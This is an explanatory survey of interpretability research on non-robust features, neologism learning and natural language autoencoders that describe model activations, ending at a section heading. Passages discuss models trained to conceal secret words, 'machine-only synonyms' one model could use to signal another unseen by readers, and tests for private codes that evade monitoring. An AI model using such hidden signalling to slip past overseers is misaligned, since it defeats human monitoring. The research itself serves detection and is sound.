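$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \text{robust: } \mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\, y\,f(x+\delta)\big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

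A useful feature that is not robust helps with ordinary pictures, but changes too small for people to notice can reverse it.

To show that networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set whose labels look wrong. For example, they might alter a picture of a dog invisibly until a network classifies it as a cat, then label it "cat". In one version of the experiment they picked each new label at random, so the visible contents of the pictures barely helped predict the labels. A new network trained on this set still did well on ordinary pictures with correct labels. It must have learned patterns in the invisible alterations that also occur in ordinary pictures. In another experiment, they removed most of the fragile features from a training set, and networks trained on what remained were harder to fool.

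These patterns could mislead a labeller even if the concept list had no gaps. A unit that responds to the invisible cat pattern would get the label "cat", and the label would predict its activity well on ordinary pictures, even though the unit is responding to a pattern that English has no word for. Ilyas and colleagues add that forcing explanations to look meaningful to people can hide features the model relies on.

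Researchers disagree about how strange these features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), a reply to Ilyas and colleagues, describes them as noise-like and meaningless to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some of them are entangled with meaningful features and may be easier to interpret than the alterations suggest. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that exploit predictive features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in a particular trained network. Such a bug would not be a concept, so an inexplicable error is only weak evidence that a network has an alien concept.

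Buckner also suggests that the patterns may be artefacts, like lens flares in photographs. A flare can help someone work out where the sun is, though no object in the scene looks like it. He connects the problem to Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the invented word "grue", which means green before some date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits "grue" as well as "green", so the evidence alone does not explain why we predict that future emeralds will be green. W. V. Quine's answer was that evolution shaped people to notice the similarities that helped their ancestors survive. Buckner points out that this justifies trusting our categories but does not show that others would work worse. A network with a different history might start from different categories and still predict well.

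Researchers do not yet know whether people could learn to recognise such features. Buckner cites one experiment in which altered pictures fooled people who saw them only briefly, and another in which people guessed the network's label more often than chance for most kinds of adversarial image. He suggests that people may miss the fragile features because their eyesight is not sharp enough, or because they cannot take in patterns spread over a whole picture. If eyesight is the obstacle, an instrument that made the patterns visible might be enough for people to grasp the concept.

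### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim cite AlphaZero's concepts and adversarial examples to argue that interpretability needs neologisms, or new words. Their premises are that models and people divide the world differently, that existing words mislead us about the differences, and that both models and people can learn new words.

The main objection to the premise that models and people divide the world differently is the convergence hypothesis, which holds that models' concepts will come to match ours as models grow and learn from more data. Models that could once barely write a coherent paragraph now write poems and code, so the range of shared concepts has clearly grown. Some evidence from chess also supports the hypothesis. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) reports many strong correspondences between human chess concepts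 and the program's representations, though AlphaZero was trained without human games.

Hewitt and colleagues, who expect superhuman models to widen the gap, reply that adversarial examples are likely to persist, and that a meaningless one-word edit to a prompt can still drastically change a model's answer. The objection also has a logical weakness, because a model can gain human and non-human concepts at the same time, as AlphaZero may have done. Similarity between models also doesn't show that they resemble people. Ilyas and colleagues argue that separately trained networks tend to learn the same fragile features, which would explain why one altered picture often fools several of them.

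Results from the infant-inspired model suggest that convergence also depends on training data. The model's early layers resembled those of models trained on large image collections, but its last layer was very different. The study attributes this difference to the narrow range of scenes the child saw. More varied data might close some gaps, but this is no reason to expect convergence in subjects where people have no expertise for models to converge on.

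One objection to the premise that existing words mislead is that a longer description corrects whatever a single word gets wrong. Hewitt and colleagues concede this, but point out that without the word "house", people could not form words such as "houseboat" and "courthouse". They also argue that a new word guards against confirmation bias. These are good reasons for specialists to coin terms, but they do not show that ordinary English cannot express a model's concepts.

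The premise that both sides can learn new words would matter less if researchers could describe a network's mechanism exactly, without words. Hewitt and colleagues reply that nobody has settled whether such a description should be at the level of layers, circuits, units, code or silicon. A network's own calculations already describe it exactly, but few people would call that understanding. A good word leaves out most details without becoming too general. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would rarely be useful, while "thing" applies to so much that it conveys very little.

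An exact description could be useful without being readable. If engineers could compute from it whether a model will ever take some dangerous action, they would not need a word for the unit responsible. The description would not help anyone decide what counts as dangerous, because that decision involves human concepts.

Hewitt and colleagues also acknowledge that a new word helps only if its concept lies just beyond what the learner already understands, an idea they take from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. Someone can use the name "neuron 1383", for example, without knowing what the neuron does. Coining words therefore suits concepts that people can describe at length, but doesn't help with those they cannot grasp.

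### Teaching a new word to a frozen model

A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. To teach it a new word, researchers add one token with its own embedding and freeze every other number in the model. They then write prompts that use the word, such as "Give me a ~short answer", and pair each prompt x with a chosen answer $y_c$ that shows the intended meaning and a rejected answer $y_r$ that does not. Training adjusts only the new embedding, $E_w$:

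$$\min_{E_w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)}\big[\mathcal{L}(x,y_c,y_r)\big].$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ falls as the model comes to favour the chosen answer over the rejected one. In the version that worked best, it also falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable than it was in the original model. Nothing else in the model changes, so it behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent.

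Hewitt and colleagues gave three demonstrations with Gemma, an open model from Google, and two of them taught the model a human concept. In one, they asked for answers of 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. Gemma never produced the requested length in their tests when the instruction used "ensure", but it did so much more often when a new word replaced "ensure". In the other, they had Gemma guess a number from 1 to 9. Its guesses were nearly always 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number, while ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. A new word for "diverse" made its guesses much more varied.

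The third demonstration used a new word to convey a concept from the model to people, rather than from people to the model. Gemma rated several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained the word on the difference between the highest-rated and lowest-rated answers. They wrote it as "good" with a small m for "machine". When prompts asked for "extremely good" answers in this sense, Gemma rated the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good" answers. A request for a "not good" tiramisu recipe produced a refusal, which reflects the low ratings Gemma often gave refusals. The researchers learned something about how Gemma rates answers, but the difference in scores is small, and ordinary words were enough to describe what they learned.

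### Models that explain their own new words

A model can sometimes describe what a newly added word means, even though its training included no definition. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained words for seven simple concepts in a later version of Gemma. When asked about the word for incorrect answers, the model wrote that such answers show "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

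An explanation like this could be a lucky guess. The plug-in test checks it by putting the explanation into the prompt in place of the new word and measuring whether it changes the model's answers in the same way as the word did. In the table, 0% is the model's normal behaviour and 100% matches the training examples. For the long descriptions, the model answered twelve questions about each word, and a stronger model summarised its replies as an instruction.

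| Concept | New word | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

These results support the objection that long descriptions are enough. On average, a paragraph of ordinary English did nearly as well as the new word, and it did much worse only for refusals and the use of "like". Single existing words did badly, so any method that gives each unit a one-word label may describe those units poorly.

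The descriptions may come only partly from the model's knowledge of its own word. Its replies to the questionnaire can also display the behaviour, for instance by being short, and the stronger model could have described that behaviour. Hewitt and colleagues suspect this happened with "like".

Some of the synonyms were very odd. Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's responses fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median for Gemini, a separate Google model, fell from 37 to 4. The researchers call such a word a machine-only synonym. One model could use it to signal something to another that a human reader would miss.

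Many of the other synonyms seem to reflect the starting point of training, when each new embedding was a copy of an existing word's embedding. The embedding for frequent use of "like" started as "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single", none of which closed more than 5% of the gap. The one for short text started as "accurate" and produced "exact", "precise" and "accurate". These did shorten the answers, but the model may still have chosen them mainly because of the starting word.

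Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, tried the method on Mistral 7B, a model from another company. Their new word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, and the plain English instruction used to produce the training examples closed 94.8%. For answers suited to schoolchildren, the new word closed 69.2% and the plain instruction 85.7%. Using both new words in one prompt closed only 23.4% of the gap for schoolchildren's answers, a poor result for a method whose supposed advantage is that words combine. Hewitt and colleagues had more success when they trained words on examples of the combinations.

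When Park and colleagues asked the model to explain its word for child-friendly answers, it sometimes invented other words, such as "Poornessily", which it defined as making things simple and easy for everyone to understand. Park and colleagues suggest that these were failed attempts to write the word it had been asked about, because its training answers had never contained that word. The invented words may therefore not be the beginnings of a private vocabulary.

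All these concepts began as human instructions, so they test whether a model can learn and explain a new name for something people already understand. Hewitt and colleagues also trained a word for a machine-defined concept, answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than to a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 66.7% of the time with the new word, compared with 28.1% when it saw five examples instead. But the plug-in scores cover only the seven concepts with human definitions, so they do not show whether Gemma could have explained the machine-defined one.

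## Describing activations in free text

In tests by Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, a paragraph of ordinary English did nearly as well as a specially trained word, and much better than any single synonym. A labeller that can write a paragraph should therefore miss less than one that has to pick a term. In the methods below, a language model writes the label, so nobody has to compile a list of concepts first. The methods differ in whether the labeller sees texts that activate a unit or the activation itself, and in how much it is trained for the task.

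### Summarising what excites a neuron

The earliest of these methods used a language model without training it further for the task. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 read passages that strongly activated a neuron in GPT-2 XL and write a short explanation of the neuron. Most of the explanations predicted the neurons' activity poorly. According to OpenAI's announcement of the work, explanations scored higher when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanations, but it still did worse than people. Most of the neurons it explained well were not very interesting, and it failed to explain many interesting ones.

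GPT-4 received only the passages, so it could describe what a neuron responds to but not what the neuron does. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron active on full stops, which might make the model start the next word with a capital letter or might count sentences. The passages would look the same either way. OpenAI also acknowledges that a neuron might represent a single concept that people do not understand or have no word for. GPT-4 would still write a short explanation for such a neuron, and only a low score would suggest a problem.

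### Putting an activation into a prompt

In early 2024, two groups had a language model read the activation itself. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, introduced the method that Gong, Yang and colleagues later tested on purple broccoli. Let h be an activation from any layer and position of a source text. While a model reads a second prompt, the program overwrites the activation of a placeholder at layer ℓ* and position i*:

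$$\bar h^{\,\ell^*}_{i^*}\leftarrow f(h).$$

The function f can leave h unchanged or convert it for a different model, so that a larger model can describe the activations of a smaller one. The logit lens is the special case where ℓ* is the last layer and f changes nothing, so the model only has to turn h into token scores. With an earlier ℓ*, the model has enough layers left to write sentences about h.

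Ghandeharioun and colleagues used Patchscopes to generate descriptions of a model's activations as it processed the last word of "Alexander the Great". From earlier to later layers, the descriptions were first about Great Britain, then the Great Depression, and finally Alexander the Great. Token lenses mostly fail in such early layers. On twelve tasks of extracting a fact from an activation, Patchscopes beat classifiers trained for them on six and did about as well on five, although it needed no training data.

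The layers after ℓ* can add information that h did not contain. A model that recognises Alexander the Great can write about Macedonia from general knowledge. The method can therefore show that a fact is recoverable from h with the model's help, but not that h contains the whole description.

Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, tried to separate the two. Their method also puts an activation in place of a placeholder, in a prompt that asks the model to summarise a message. They then score each word $t_i$ of the summary by how much the activation raised its probability, given the prompt I and the words before it:

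$$\text{relevance}(t_i)=P(t_i\mid I,\,t_{<i},\,h)-P(t_i\mid I,\,t_{<i}).$$

Their example is the description "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", and the probabilities used here are invented. If "Everest" has a probability of 0.90 with the activation in place and 0.01 without it, its relevance is the difference, 0.89. If "attraction" has probabilities of 0.80 and 0.78, its relevance is only 0.02, because almost any model would finish "a popular tourist" that way. A low score doesn't prove that the activation lacks the idea, since the earlier words may already have made the word easy to predict.

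Chen and colleagues tested the method on text-based games, where the model had to report the state of an object. It recovered 60–80% of this information, about as much as a classifier trained on 100 examples. But the prompt gave the model two states to choose from, so the test didn't measure the quality of free descriptions.

### Training a model to answer questions

A language model never receives another layer's activations as input during ordinary training, so it is not surprising that untrained describers often give the usual answer, as they did with the purple broccoli. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models (trained them further on a narrower set of examples) to answer questions about activations, and called these models activation oracles.

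The question follows one or more placeholders, and the program adds an activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each of them, early in the network:

$$h'=h+\|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}.$$

The scaling gives v the same length as h, so the oracle can accept activations of very different sizes. Training used about a million examples of three kinds.

1. *Hidden instructions.* The oracle answers questions about a model that has been told to behave in some way, such as talking like a pirate.
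2. *Yes-or-no questions.* The oracle judges properties of a text from its activations, such as whether a film review is positive.
3. *Missing text.* The oracle predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations.

Only the first two need labelled answers. The third can use any text, and adding it improved most results.

An oracle could do well just by recovering the input text from the activations and answering from that. To guard against this, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on made-up biographies, then gave them only a person's name and asked the oracle for facts that were not in the input, such as the person's favourite food. Accuracy was about 14% for three open models, compared with 5% for an untrained describer, and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. In another test, models had learned to hint at a secret word but never write it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases,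 compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. These are clear improvements, but the oracle was still usually wrong, which makes it hard to use when nobody knows the answer. Karvonen and colleagues report that it often guesses, because nothing in its training taught it to express doubt.

An oracle can answer in any words, but it will not report whether a model represents its user as a child if nobody thinks to ask. A broad question such as "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" avoids the need to think of the specific concept, though the answer still depends on what the training examples covered. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained their own oracles and found that simple rewordings of the question moved scores by up to 10%.

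*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) improves the method with better conversational data, activations from several layers and positions, and a stronger injection. It concludes that the largest gains will probably come from a better training task that needs no labels.

### Answers that pass through a list of concepts

An oracle doesn't show which part of the activation its answer is based on. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by combining an oracle with a learned dictionary. An encoder converts each activation into a mixture of 16 concepts from a dictionary of 32,768. A language model, the decoder, receives only those concepts and the question. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to select concepts that are useful for many questions.

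The encoder and decoder first train together on web text. The program divides a passage into three pieces of 16 tokens, the model under study processes the first two, and the decoder predicts the third from the concepts active in the second. The encoder then stays fixed while the decoder learns to answer questions about the model's assumptions about its user. On questions about gender and age, which were not in this training, the hybrid eventually did about as well as a decoder given the full activations.

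People can check the decoder's answers against the active concepts. When Llama 3.1 8B refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder attributed about half of the refusals to legal liability. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that included legal contexts and responsibility. This is only weak support for the decoder's answer, because the description also covers full stops and references to future events. The evidence is better for the decoder's account of why the model rated 9.11 above 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates in about 30% of cases, date-related concepts were active in over 90%, and earlier researchers had corrected the error by suppressing neurons related to dates.

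However, the list of concepts can leave out what matters. For one type of disguised request for dangerous instructions, the decoder identified what the model was about to do more than three times as often without the concept layer. Concept labels can also be unhelpful. When the model assumed its user was a man, two of the relevant concepts were labelled with the names "Jeff" and "Luis". The decoder could use them, but a person searching the labels for "male" would have found neither.

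### A round trip through English

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe activations in free text, without needing a question or a list of concepts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues based NLAs on the idea that a good description of an activation should make it possible to rebuild it. An NLA has two halves, and both start as copies of the language model being studied.

- The *verbaliser* receives an activation h in place of a token in a fixed prompt and writes a description z.
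- The *reconstructor* reads z and computes an estimate ĥ of the activation. It keeps only the layers up to the one that h came from, and a learned linear map, plus a constant, converts its last activation into ĥ.

The structure resembles an SAE, with text in place of the list of dictionary strengths. Training minimises the average squared error of the round trip:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim \text{verbaliser}(h)}\big[\|h-\text{reconstructor}(z)\|_2^2\big].$$

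The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the original activation from a description.

The verbaliser cannot learn this way because it outputs separate words, and there is no slope to measure between one word and another. It learns by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several outputs and training makes the better ones more likely. Suppose the verbaliser writes four descriptions of one activation, and the reconstructor's errors are 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The average is 0.4, so training makes the first description more likely and the last less likely. Training updates both halves on every batch, but holds the current reconstructor fixed when scoring the verbaliser's descriptions.

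The loss doesn't require the text to be readable. In early runs that started from plain copies of the model, some descriptions turned into gibberish while the reconstruction kept improving. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent this in two ways.

The first is a warm start, in which the researchers cut texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. One text about Korean history stopped at "the Annals of the Jos", and Claude's list included the formal style of a chronicle and the need to complete the word "Joseon". The verbaliser then learned to produce these lists from the activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the lists. Claude saw the text but not the activation, so its lists are guesses about what the activation contains, and the researchers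 write that their prompt to Claude "deliberately leads the witness".

The second is a penalty for drifting away from the warm start. In simplified form, the verbaliser maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\|h-\hat h\|_2^2\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\text{verbaliser}\,\|\,\text{verbaliser at the start}\big),$$

where the KL divergence measures how far its word probabilities have moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Gibberish was very improbable at the start, so it would have to improve the reconstruction a great deal to be worth its cost.

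### Measuring the round trip

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the error with that of a lazy reconstructor that always answers with the mean activation $\bar h$:

$$\text{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|_2^2}.$$

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and the mean scores 0. Here is an example with four activations of two numbers each.

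| Activation | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.20 |
| (−1, 0) | (−0.8, 0) | 0.04 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0.4) | 0.36 |
| (0, −1) | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.40 |

The average error is 0.25. The mean activation is (0, 0), at a squared distance of 1 from all four activations, so the FVE is 1 − 0.25/1 = 0.75. The average doesn't show that the worst reconstruction has ten times the error of the best.

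The FVE can also fail to reveal that a rare concept is missing. Suppose a concept occurs in one activation in a thousand and accounts for 30% of the variance there. Descriptions that always omit it lower the FVE by only 0.0003. An SAE that leaves out such a concept can use the dictionary entry for something more common. A verbaliser has no dictionary to fill, so a description that includes the concept when it occurs can score better than one that doesn't. Both halves of an NLA also start from a language model that has already learned rare words. In principle, rare concepts are therefore less of a problem for an NLA than for an SAE, though training still includes few examples of them.

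The warm start alone gave an FVE of about 0.3–0.4, and training raised it to 0.6–0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps added roughly the same amount.

### Whether better reconstruction means better descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether a reader of the descriptions could recover facts that the activation should contain. Scores on all five tests rose during training for each of three Claude models, but some gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% on classification questions for the Claude Opus 4.6 NLA. Most of what this test measures was apparently already available after the warm start, although the activation may also lack the rest, or the test may be noisy. The Opus 4.6 NLA had a lower FVE than the other two throughout, yet did best on four of the five tests, so FVE is a poor guide for comparing NLAs of different models.

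A greater worry was that the two halves might develop a private code, using word choice or order to carry information that a reader cannot see. To test for this, the researchers altered the descriptions before the reconstructor read them. Shuffling the points, paraphrasing the text and translating it into French each lowered the FVE only slightly, and the loss did not grow during training. A code that relied on particular English words would be very unlikely to survive translation. Removing contradictions and shortening the text to two or three sentences lowered the FVE substantially, but these changes also remove ordinary information.

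The researchers also edited a description to see whether the model's behaviour would change to match. Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", which it normally rhymes with "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both descriptions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between its outputs to the model's activation at that position. When the addition was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the second line usually ended in "mouse" or "house". The edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

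The edited text contained the word "mouse", so the addition may have just made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. The prompt asked for an odd number, but a piece of code in the instructions implied a reward for even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description increased the share of odd answers more than a random change to the activation did. The edit did not mention an answer, so it must have acted on something that influenced the choice. The set-up was fragile, since small changes to the prompt also affected whether the model answered with odd or even numbers.

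### Which limit has gone

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the change from SAEs to NLAs as replacing a learned dictionary with ordinary English. The table compares the methods by what someone has to supply before each can produce a description.

| Method | Fixed list of concepts | Question or prompt from the user | Labelled training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
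| J-lens | The model's tokens | No | No |
| SAE | Learned entries, labelled later | No | No |
| Patchscopes and SelfIE | None | Yes | No |
| Activation oracle | None | Yes | Yes |
| Predictive Concept Decoder | 32,768 learned concepts | Yes | Yes |
| NLA | None | No | Claude's summaries, for the warm start |

An NLA's vocabulary is therefore limited only by English, which can express most of the missing concepts described so far, such as "pet" and "vertical rails".

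It matters almost as much that the NLA doesn't need a question. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions referred to the user's supposed first language well before the model switched to it. This led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. They doubt that anyone would have thought to ask an oracle the right question. An unprompted description is also better evidence than an answer, because a question suggests what to guess.

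Descriptions in English are still limited by the concepts English can express. Translating them into French preserves nearly the same information, but French relies on the same human concepts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information cannot be put into words, such as the trigger of a hidden behaviour that the model cannot report but other methods can detect. One response is to write examples instead of descriptions, as De Schamphelaere and colleagues do. In their multiple-choice test, the examples led to the right choice for 96% of topics and 84% of behaviours, about as often as an NLA's descriptions did, and were about a quarter as long. All the concepts in this test had names, so the results don't show whether examples do better for concepts without names.

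The warm start also limits the descriptions, though more subtly. Claude's instructions for writing the summaries listed ten kinds of feature to consider, including syntax, genre, style and the logic of an argument, but none concerned a model's aims or its beliefs about its own situation. Such a list influences what the describer looks for. It doesn't fully determine the descriptions, since NLAs sometimes describe a model's suspicion that it is being tested. But the short paragraphs with topic headings that Claude favoured persisted through training, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the summaries introduce biases they have not studied. Dubach (2026), in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, argues that the descriptions sound like an inner monologue partly because Claude's summaries did, and that the KL penalty then preserves this voice.

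Training should remove some habits more easily than others. A remark that appears in every description gives the reconstructor no information and uses up space, so only the KL penalty favours keeping it. A habit that carries some information, such as beginning with the genre of the text, is much more likely to survive.

A description has fewer than 500 tokens, which prevents the verbaliser from simply copying out a long input. The limit also forces it to leave out some concepts, and it keeps those that help most with reconstruction. Writing this much text for each activation is slow. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so someone has to choose which tokens to describe.

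Finally, an FVE of 0.6–0.8 leaves 20–40% of the variance unexplained. As with the J-lens, some of this may be routine processing that nobody would want described. Nobody knows how much of it consists of concepts the verbaliser failed to express, and the FVE does not distinguish the two.

### More layers, more positions and more training

A standard NLA describes the activation from one layer at one position, and the choice of layer affects the description. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained NLAs on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and applied them to models that other researchers had fine-tuned to conceal a secret word. For six of the words, the NLA found the word more reliably when given an activation from an earlier layer, even though it was trained only on layer 24.

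They therefore built a verbaliser that receives 28 layers at once. It was better at finding those six words and did about as well or better on the other tests. The reconstructor still rebuilds only layer 24, because having it rebuild more layers brought no benefit. As a result, the verbaliser is rewarded for describing information from other layers only when that helps the reconstructor predict layer 24.

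A second extension adds a weighted average of the activations at earlier positions, which improved guesses about when a book was written but made little difference elsewhere. A third averages up to 256 activations so that one description can cover a whole stretch of text, which would make it practical to describe long transcripts. Averaging keeps a concept at full strength if it is present at every position, as unrelated details cancel out, but shrinks a concept present at only one of 16 positions to a sixteenth of its strength. The secret words, which showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply, became harder to find as the stretch grew. Signs that the model had invented a fact became easier to find until the stretch was longer than the invented text.

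Bazzani and Mossing also found good evidence that descriptions can contain more than a model will report. They gave Qwen3-8B either a document or NLA descriptions of a few activations from that document, and asked for the age of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. Qwen3-8B answered more accurately from the descriptions for almost all of 32 wordings of the request. The far more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the result reflects what a small model fails to report rather than information found only in activations.

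Scores on every test improved during the first 100 training steps, but those for a book's period and for mentioning the methods behind mathematical answers later fell, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details that help reconstruction were replacing details useful to a reader. If so, the training objective determines what gets described, much as an SAE's objective determines which concepts get an entry.

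### Describing the difference between two models

If someone fine-tunes a model, the difference between its activations before and after should capture what changed. A verbaliser can usefully describe that difference only if its text reflects the result of adding and subtracting activations. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested this with analogies, such as taking the activation for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman". None of the natural language autoencoders (NLAs) had been trained on such mixtures. At the most informative position, 80–87% of the descriptions contained the expected word, here "queen", and the subtracted word almost never appeared. When the last of the three words never elicited the expected word on its own, the expected word still appeared in 77–82% of descriptions.

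An NLA trained on one model can also describe lightly fine-tuned versions of it. The FVE changed little or rose for versions of three of the four models. For versions of the largest, Llama 3.3 70B, the FVE fell by 0.24–0.39 on prompts related to the fine-tuning. The original NLA no longer worked for a version of Qwen2.5 with extensive further training on code.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues then described the differences between ordinary models and versions with a secret word. The descriptions named the word for most of these versions, even when the prompts had nothing to do with it. They named it most often at positions before the user's message. A description seldom both named the word and mentioned concealment. The researchers suspect that one concept crowds out the other in such a short text.

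Patterns learned during the warm start caused problems when the change was a general tendency instead of a word. For models fine-tuned to give harmful advice, the descriptions typically began with a text's genre and format and mentioned the subject of the advice only in passing. A language model that read the descriptions mostly mistook the genre for the main finding. On average, it identified the change less well from these descriptions (2.67 out of 5) than from an activation oracle's answers (3.18).

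Further training on differences helped Qwen2.5 much more than Gemma 3 12B. Blasi Núñez and colleagues rewarded the verbaliser for naming the secret words of six fine-tuned versions and the answers to analogies, then tested it on seven versions with other secret words. The share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8% for Qwen2.5, but only from 5.9% to 10.0% for Gemma 3 12B. Qwen2.5's descriptions seldom named another version's secret word, so the verbaliser had not simply learned to list likely nouns. The training also made Qwen2.5's verbaliser less likely to mention that there was a secret, as words that suggest concealment became less common by 9 percentage points on average.

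## Whether free-text descriptions are true

A description can identify an activation without being true of it. If only one person at a party is wearing a red hat, "the dentist in the red hat" identifies her even if she is an accountant. Training a natural language autoencoder (NLA) directly rewards identification, because it favors descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation.

Whether a description is true is harder to determine, because its claims concern different things. Anyone with the input text can check a claim that the text mentions a Korean king, but a claim that the model is planning to refuse a request is much harder to check. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it, and does not assess whether it describes the model's later computation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify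 Without Explaining*, by Kristina Šekrst and Barbara Geld, sets a stricter standard, under which an explanation is faithful only if the activation contributes to the output in the way the explanation says.

### Identifying and characterising

Šekrst and Geld give the example of a description with two clauses: the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first clause identifies the activation, and the second characterises it. In the extreme case, the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the first clause alone, so deleting the second, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, doesn't lower the score. If the second clause does affect the reconstruction, the score depends only on whether its wording moves the rebuilt activation closer to the original.

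They contrast this with testing an explanation by intervention. In an earlier study, Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found a feature for Texas that seemed to lead to the answer, "Austin". When they replaced it with a feature for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed this way. But such tests take a lot of work for every prompt.

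In the rabbit experiment, changing "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description often changed the model's rhyme, which looks like a counterexample. Šekrst and Geld reply that the changed rhyme supported the description, but that the reconstruction score would have been just as high for a false description that picked out the same activation. That is fair, but their conclusion that the score is "completely insensitive" to characterising claims goes further than their argument, since they accept that such claims can affect the reconstruction. If an activation encodes a plan to soften bad news, mentioning the plan should often help to reconstruct the activation. Scoring descriptions by reconstruction therefore makes them more likely to be true, but doesn't guarantee it.

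### Swapping words without changing the score

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that the descriptions are true. For example, suppose a natural language autoencoder correctly describes one activation from a model that is about to refuse a request and another from a model that is about to help. If we swapped "refuse" and "help" in every description and had the reconstructor swap them back first, the score would stay the same even though both descriptions would be false.

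| What the model is about to do | Description after the swap | Text the reconstructor uses | Squared error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | "about to help" | "about to refuse" | 0.1 |
| Help | "about to refuse" | "about to help" | 0.2 |

The reconstructor works from the same text as before, so the average error is still 0.15 and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) does not change. But a person who reads the new descriptions as ordinary English is now wrong both times.

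The proof covers any one-to-one rewriting of descriptions, σ, that the reconstructor can undo:

$$(\text{reconstructor}\circ\sigma^{-1})\circ(\sigma\circ\text{verbaliser})=\text{reconstructor}\circ\text{verbaliser}.$$

Here ∘ means that the step on its right happens first. The two rewritings cancel, so every score that depends only on the round trip stays the same. But σ affects what a person learns, because that depends on whether they understand the words in the way the verbaliser uses them.

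This shows only what is possible. Denamganaï notes that reconstruction and usefulness to a reader may still be correlated among the NLAs that training produces. The warm start and the penalty for drifting from it also make a wholesale swap of word meanings unlikely. If one did occur, translating the descriptions into French might not reveal it, because a reconstructor that takes "help" to mean refusal could read the French word the same way.

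A less extreme version of the problem has occurred in practice. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner changed only the summaries used for the warm start. An NLA that started from implausible summaries had nearly the same FVE as the ordinary one (0.68 compared with 0.70), but a language model judged about a tenth as many of its claims plausible (0.7% compared with 7.6%), and both rates were low.

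### Telling a true account from a false one

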